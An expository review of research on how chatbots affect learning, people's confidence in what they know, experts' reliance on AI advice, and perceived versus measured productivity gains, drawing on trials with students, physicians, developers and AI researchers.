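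The researchers also graded the explanations, which helps because a larger fall in ratings doesn't by itself show that the chatbot group was more overconfident to begin with. According to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint of the study, students in the chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations than students who had read the same texts directly. So even if both groups started out equally confident, the chatbot group's confidence was less justified.

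Each group had only about a third of the 102 students, and the main comparison has a wide margin of error. The true difference between the two groups of readers could be anything from almost nothing to about one point. The chatbot could return only prepared texts. With an ordinary chatbot, a student could have asked about a difficult step, which might have improved the explanation or only made the student more confident. The result needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

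Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran much larger experiments and got a different answer. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), describes seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a practical subject from either a language model or ordinary search results, then wrote advice to a friend. In the first experiment, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either Google or ChatGPT (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*).

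People who used a language model to learn about a subject wrote shorter advice on it, with fewer facts and more overlap with what others wrote. According to Price (2025), in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the subject. They found the advice from people who had used a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

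Melumad and Yun tested whether the model had simply given people less information. They gave 1,979 participants the same facts, either as linked pages or as a ChatGPT-style summary, and those who read the summary still wrote less substantial advice. The same thing happened when everyone used Google but one group learned from its AI-written overview and the other from the usual links.

In these experiments, people who learned from a chatbot said that they had learned less, and they were right, at least if their advice is a fair guide to what they knew. This suggests that chatbots don't simply inflate confidence. These people had spent less time learning and had put less thought into their advice, and they may have taken this as a sign that they hadn't learned much.

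But the advice is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Nobody tested what participants knew, and someone who knows a lot about tomatoes can still write dull advice about them. Hedrih points out that participants were paid the same however good their advice was. Melumad and Yun found that the language-model group felt less invested in the advice, so some of the difference may reflect effort rather than knowledge.

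The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to. Aslanov and Felmer asked students how well they could explain something, while Melumad and Yun asked people how much they had learned. A person could say that she had learned little from a chatbot and still overrate her ability to explain a zipper. Melumad and Yun also used a different comparison group, people who had searched the web. Searching the web itself raises confidence, so chatbot users could be less confident than web searchers and still overrate what they know.

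The topic may also matter. Planting a garden is mostly a procedure, and the illusion Rozenblit and Keil found did not extend to procedures. No one has yet compared procedures with mechanisms in a single chatbot experiment, so this explanation remains a guess.

Many researchers expect chatbots to weaken people's awareness of what they know. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) collects work on what it calls metacognitive laziness, in which people check their understanding less because instant, fluent answers remove the usual signs of difficulty. Melumad and Yun's participants evidently kept some of this awareness, as did most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), who said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error.

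*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported becoming more mentally engaged but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. Feeling engaged differs from feeling knowledgeable, though a student could easily confuse the two.

Even people who know they have learned little may not try to learn more. In one of Melumad and Yun's experiments, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, but only about one in four clicked on a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. Nguyen describes a feeling of clarity as the signal to stop, but these participants seem to have stopped without much of that feeling, perhaps because they had enough to finish a paid task.

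### What people can do without the model

The most direct way to find out what someone has learned with a chatbot is to test them without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers learning Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

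The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who hadn't, a fairly large difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. They weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. But all of them finished both tasks, whereas four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Finding errors is the kind of ability that Ylikoski counts as understanding.

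These programmers also seem to have had a rough sense of how much they had learned. As in Melumad and Yun's experiments, the group that learned less, here the one with AI, also reported learning less. That group found the tasks easier, but both groups found the quiz about equally hard. The programmers rated their learning on a scale rather than predicting their quiz scores, so the ratings can't show whether either group was overconfident.

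Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted this in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
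| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts were among the fastest, so learning something did not have to take them much more time. People who pasted in the assistant's code and then asked about it would have looked almost identical to those who only pasted it in, until the follow-up questions.

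However, this compares only four people with two. The programmers also chose their own way of working, and those who were better or more curious may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The trial provides good evidence that access to AI reduced learning in this setting, but only weak evidence about which habits prevent the loss. Researchers would have to assign the habits at random to test them.

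In pilot studies for this trial, 35 percent of the people on one online platform who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched platforms and used screen recordings to check for cheating. Similar cheating in other experiments would make the groups with and without AI look more alike than they should. It probably wasn't common in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, because their group without AI scored about the same as people had before ChatGPT existed.

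Other experiments have also found that people can perform better with AI without learning more. Fernandes and colleagues cite work by Hamsa Bastani and others, in which students did 48 percent better at mathematics with ChatGPT but 17 percent worse than a control group in exams. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a repeated finding that AI improves people's performance while they use it, but their later ability without it stays the same or falls. The results vary greatly with how people interact with the AI.

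There is also evidence that chatbots help people learn. According to *The calculator analogy*, four large meta-analyses from 2025, which pooled many studies, found that students who used language models generally gained in achievement and knowledge. The paper treats these results as provisional because the studies are recent and used very different methods.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled only randomised trials. In 12 studies with 955 participants, learning aids that used a language model to adapt to the student raised knowledge scores by about half a standard deviation. Results varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from a sizeable loss to a very large gain, and the review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

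The difference in purpose may explain why these results are better than Shen and Tamkin's. A learning aid is meant to teach, and a student who uses one is usually trying to learn. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as quickly as possible and gave them an assistant that would do the whole job if asked. A researcher who wants her next training run to succeed is more like those programmers, unless she sets out to learn why the last one failed.

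Researchers don't know how much ordinary use of AI helps or harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that controlled experiments can measure learning only in small numbers of people, while AI companies' records cover enormous numbers of users but don't measure what they have learned. It does not argue that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who use AI in their daily work and test them periodically without it.

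## Do scientists and other experts check a model's answers enough?

Most participants in the chatbot experiments were working on subjects they knew little about. Experienced researchers might catch more of a model's mistakes in their own field, but this depends partly on automation bias. This is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for themselves.

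Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates them. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it.

The researcher with the failed training run would make an error of commission if she discarded good data because the language model's explanation attributed the failure to corrupted data. If she asked the model to look for faults in her code, got back three small ones and never looked for the serious fourth, she would make an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to catch because the model's answer doesn't mention the missed fault, so she has nothing to check.

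### Pilots and doctors before chatbots

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. According to *Black Box Warning*, a medical article, autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because they made pilots complacent. The same problem turned up in hospitals. In one study the article describes, when a machine reading heart traces wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis a quarter of the time. One patient in ten got unnecessary drugs as a result.

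In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on automation bias, focusing on software that advises clinicians. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review covered how often the bias occurs, what affects it and how to reduce it, and concluded that relying too heavily on automated advice can lead people to adopt wrong judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

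Experience helps experts catch a model's mistakes, but sometimes only a little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

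### Wrong advice from a language model

Those suggestions came without reasons, but a language model can include reasons with its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors could resist a model's bad advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

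Three assessors, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the suggested next steps. Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Physicians given flawed advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group.

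This figure is an average over all six cases, but only three contained flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 percent of the physicians in both groups chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

However, no group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the loss may come from not getting good advice rather than from following bad advice. The trial therefore can't show that these physicians would have done better without a model. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It does show that wrong advice still did harm after 20 hours of training.

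The most encouraging evidence that experience helps comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions with an AI system's diagnosis. Some participants also read a language model's explanation of the diagnosis. The laypeople only had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. With the model's explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the diagnosis was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Wrong diagnoses made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy.

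In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an initial opinion. That is plausible, but these physicians had to name the disease from a photograph alone, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time. Wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy, however readily they accepted it.

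A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. The students were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right. Physicians were also more likely to defer to the AI in this way if they saw its diagnosis before making their own.

A model can also lead specialists to abandon correct answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 doctors working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. For each of 16 questions, the doctors gave their own answer, then saw one from a language model that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. None of the model's mistakes were planted.

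Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But they were much worse at resisting a wrong answer that seemed to have a source. Among doctors who had been right when the model was wrong, 23 of the 25 who thought no citation supported the model's answer kept their own, compared with only 8 of the 23 who thought at least one did.

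Chanda and colleagues think the doctors mistook passages about the right disease or drug for evidence that the answer was correct. The numbers are small, and the experimenters did not vary the citations at random, so doctors who were already half persuaded may have judged the passages more generously. Still, researchers who ask a model about the literature also often get a claim followed by references that are at least on the right topic.

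People may not notice whether AI advice helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they had noticed that it changed their answers, but apparently not whether it improved them.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people who consult a chatbot often stop reasoning altogether. In what they call cognitive surrender, people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning.

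The participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short rationale.

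People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of that influence. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. With the chatbot available, people got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent right when it was faulty.

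Having the chatbot also made people more confident. Their confidence was 77.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Their average accuracy was only about five points higher, so confidence rose roughly twice as much as accuracy. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more faulty answers.

In a second experiment, people with a 30-second limit were less accurate than people with unlimited time, but they followed faulty answers about as often. In the third experiment, with 450 people, the researchers tried to make participants more careful. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right.

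| Result in the third experiment | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot's answer was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot's answer was faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected a faulty answer after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected faulty answers about twice as often as the other group, but still followed more than half of them. They also did better without the chatbot, so their drop in performance from a faulty answer was no smaller. They did about 19 points worse than when working alone, while the other group did about 12 points worse. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback.

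People in this experiment were more often right when they felt more confident. But they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had given them a right or a faulty answer.

These results show that people rely heavily on a chatbot, but not that they have stopped thinking. Someone who considers the chatbot's rationale and finds it convincing will submit the same answer as someone who copies the answer without reading the rationale. To tell them apart, experimenters would need to observe what people do between seeing the answer and accepting it.

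### When checking less is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, because the AI may be better at the task. They designed their chatbot to be wrong about half the time. A participant who had found ChatGPT reliable on easy puzzles had good reason to trust it at first. People who received feedback had less reason to keep trusting it, though they had only seven puzzles in which to learn that it was unreliable.

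So a person who accepts a wrong answer has not necessarily shown automation bias. She may have had a sensible policy and been unlucky. The bias lies in checking less than the stakes and the model's record justify. Ignoring time spent on false alarms, a check is worth making when:

error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose a researcher gets 1,000 answers from a model in a year. Checking an answer takes ten minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, so checking them all would take about 167 hours. Each total below is the hours she spends checking plus the hours she loses to errors she misses.

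| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Cost of each missed error | Total if she checks nothing | Expected total if she checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 20 hours | 171 hours |
| 20 | 40 hours | 800 hours | 327 hours |
| 2 | 40 hours | 80 hours | 183 hours |
| 2 | 1,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 567 hours |

In the first case she should check nothing, because fixing an error takes an hour, which is less time than searching for it. If each error wastes a week, she should check everything. If the model then becomes ten times more reliable, checking is no longer worthwhile. In the last case the model is just as reliable, but checking is clearly worthwhile because a single missed error could ruin months of work. She would see 998 correct answers that year, so her experience would give her almost no warning.

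A researcher can do better than checking every answer or none by checking only those where a mistake would have serious consequences. To do this, she needs to know which answers those are and roughly how often the model is wrong about that sort of question. The error rate is hard to judge because, as Steyvers and colleagues found, people trust longer explanations more but don't get better at spotting wrong ones.

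Experts can also trust a model too little. Medical Economics describes research in which having a human double-check an AI made the results worse when the AI alone was better than the humans. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues were no more accurate than the model even after seeing its answers, and they rejected its correct advice in about a third of the cases where they had been wrong.

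### Evidence from working scientists

Few experiments have tested how well scientists check a model's work. No one appears to have run a trial like the one in Pakistan on scientists, planting errors in a model's literature summary, data analysis, peer review or proof and counting how many of them caught the errors.

The large experiment closest to this question is *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the numerical results of published social science papers and find errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest left the checks to an AI, giving it only minimal guidance.

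The teams with an AI assistant reproduced results about as often as the teams without one but found significantly fewer major errors, though they found 0.4 more per team than the AI-led teams did. The assisted teams may have found fewer than the unassisted teams because they looked less carefully for problems that ChatGPT had not mentioned, which would be errors of omission. They may also have lost time writing prompts, and a count of errors can't distinguish the two explanations.

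*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* appeared in a journal in May 2026, but the experiment was already in a 2025 discussion paper, so the AI was much weaker than current models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a later study in which an AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. A team with a model like that might find more errors than a team without one, even if its members checked less themselves.

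Other randomised studies measured how much AI helps researchers. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), 64 junior ophthalmologists had two weeks to build a system for identifying cataracts. With ChatGPT, 87.5 percent completed the project, compared with 25 percent without it. That is a large gain for people with little technical training, but completing the project doesn't mean they noticed its mistakes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which five evaluators made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, with or without AI agents. The evaluators co-wrote the study and chose the papers themselves, so they may have been more alert than most users.

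For everyday analysis, the evidence comes from interviews. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed scientists at a research university and examined logs of their exchanges with models. The scientists often used the models to navigate unfamiliar programming languages and code libraries. O'Brien discusses how they verified the code and warns that generated code could influence the parameters of an analysis without the scientist realising it. Interviews can reveal how scientists check code, but not how often their checks miss a mistake.

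Published papers provide some direct evidence of missed errors. According to *Position* (2026), a review found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, flagged more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent work. Authors and reviewers had missed these citations, although looking up a reference takes a minute. NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers, so the 51 were a small minority. But invented references are unusually easy to detect afterwards, and nobody knows how many subtler errors got through.

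Scientists also missed many errors before they had language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that peer review catches fewer errors than people assume, and that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. It cites a 2018 study in which researchers sought data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 percent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found few comparable measurements for published proofs, so we lack a good baseline for how well mathematicians check proofs without AI.

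The trials with doctors and students must therefore substitute, imperfectly, for much of the missing evidence. Their participants had minutes to answer questions with known answers. A scientist can spend a week on one result, run the code again or ask a colleague, all of which should help her catch mistakes. But she rarely gets the immediate feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants.

The finding most likely to carry over is that people resist bad advice better when they know enough to judge it. Scientists know enough in their own specialism, but O'Brien's interviews suggest that they often use models for work outside it. For example, a biologist might ask for code in a statistics package she doesn't know well. If the code contains a setting that changes her result, she may be no better able to notice it than a layperson is to judge a mole.

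## Does research with AI feel more productive than it is?

A researcher who works with a language model can't easily tell how much it speeds up her work, because she does each task only once. If the model helps her fix her training code in an hour, she never finds out how long the fix would have taken her alone. The best evidence on this comes from software developers, whose tasks have a clear end and so are easier to time than research.

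### METR's 2025 trial

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, timed 16 experienced developers working with and without AI (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers all worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had worked on their project for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

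Each developer listed jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a language model built in, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models at the time. Afterwards the developers reported how long they spent on each job, including any changes a colleague asked for when reviewing the code.

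The developers defined the jobs before the coin flip, so using AI to write longer code or split one job into several could not inflate the results. Earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done.

The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers calculated the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

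They also adjusted for difficulty, because the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers thought AI had cut a one-hour job to 48 minutes, but on average the job took 71 minutes with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent slower, but the speed-up the developers felt is far outside that range.

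The developers reported the measured times themselves, so they had recorded the evidence of the slowdown job by job and still believed that AI had sped them up. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which jobs would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

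Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. One was that the developers already knew the code very well, and AI slowed them more on the jobs they knew best. The researchers therefore warn against applying the result to small projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have saved a lot of time. The models tested are also long out of date. The more lasting result is that experienced people could be wrong about whether a tool was helping them, even after using it for many hours.

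### The second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with a margin from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both results suggest a speed-up but are also consistent with a small slowdown.

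METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some jobs because the coin flip might have required them to work without AI. One developer said they avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without.

Suppose a developer has eight jobs that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without it but only 2 with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45 percent. If she leaves the last two out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time.

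METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Others worked on something else while an AI agent handled a task, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and by more than its figures suggest, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found an overall speed-up of 6 percent. The speed-up was 12 percent on jobs where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5 percent on the rest. This suggests the developers had some idea where AI would help, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference.

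TFD then assumed that half the jobs and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those AI had helped most. This raised the estimate to about 20 percent. The new estimate is a rough guess because nobody has data on the missing jobs. If many of them were like the 20-hour example, the true figure could be much higher.

### Speed and value

A developer who uses AI to finish a 20-hour job in two hours has saved 18 hours only if she would otherwise have done the job by hand. If the job wasn't worth 20 hours to her, she has gained something, but less than 18 hours' worth. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately when it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026.

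The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. In one version, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

METR gives an example of how the speed of work and its value can differ. An academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work and the other four using AI to build a website, which would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 156 hours, so she has worked 3.9 times as fast. But if the website matters little to her research, the value of her week has hardly changed.

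Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents gave answers of at least tenfold to two or more of the questions about value. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may have overcorrected. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is also far from representative.

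In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey like this as part of its case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that case and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, partly because it was small and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence.

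### Counting code

Companies can also count what their developers produce, but these counts can leave out the extra work that AI creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from 22,000 developers, collected by the company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than output. A developer who finishes sooner feels the benefit at once, while the extra work may fall to a colleague weeks later.

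Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what an eightfold increase in code could mean for research. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, such as deciding what to test. Even if coding became instantaneous, she could only double the number of projects she finished, and so double her code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that people are writing code they would not have bothered with before. Some of it may be useful, but it is probably worth less per line.

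### Real acceleration at Anthropic

The speed-up may still be real. Between August and October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

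METR measured how quickly models' scores rose on Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's scores on many tests. This is stronger evidence than a survey because it depends mainly on what the models could do, not on how productive people felt. In the main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

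In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

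Brinsa also describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures could be right, because a researcher could do her own tasks 12 times faster and still have to wait for a training run. The polls therefore don't show that staff overestimated the effect sixfold, but the 12 would be a badly misleading measure of the company's progress.

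People who distrust the feeling of productivity can underestimate how much AI speeds up research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Much of the evidence for this speedup comes from tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain how far the speedup extends to open-ended research, where researchers have to choose which ideas to pursue, usually before anyone knows whether they will work.

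### Ideas that looked better on paper

In an earlier study, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both sources. They randomly assigned 24 researchers an idea from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 an idea from a human expert. The ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve their mathematics.

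The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could adjust details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project. 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table compares their average scores, out of 10, with the scores experts had given the same ideas before anyone ran the experiments.

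| Measure | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. On effectiveness, the AI ideas' score fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas' by 0.05. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures and ended up below those for the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, the difference in final scores could be due to chance.

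The reviewers of the written proposals often assumed that the method would work. One thought an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that they might not. The later reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded, and they also noticed problems that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as high computing costs and comparisons with only the weakest existing methods.

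Six of the AI ideas called for people to evaluate the results, sometimes native speakers of several languages, but the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of the six had impressed reviewers largely because of the planned human study. When Si and colleagues left out all six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

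Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution doesn't obviously explain the difference either. But the people working on AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them, which might account for part of it.

The experts were not especially good at judging human ideas on paper either. For both kinds of idea, the scores before and after were mostly only weakly related. But the experts' errors about human ideas roughly cancelled out on three of the four measures, while they tended to overrate AI ideas. A researcher who picked the most exciting proposals from a mixed pile would therefore have chosen too many AI ideas. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may propose better ideas, but reviewers would still have to judge those proposals before seeing any results.

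### Why the work feels faster

People may mistake saved effort for saved time. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Some developers in the 2025 trial found work with AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor after the study. An hour of reading suggestions may feel shorter than an hour of looking for a bug. In the second trial, one developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking a taxi, but a taxi saves time as well as effort. Neither trial measured whether the people who saved the most effort misjudged their time the most.

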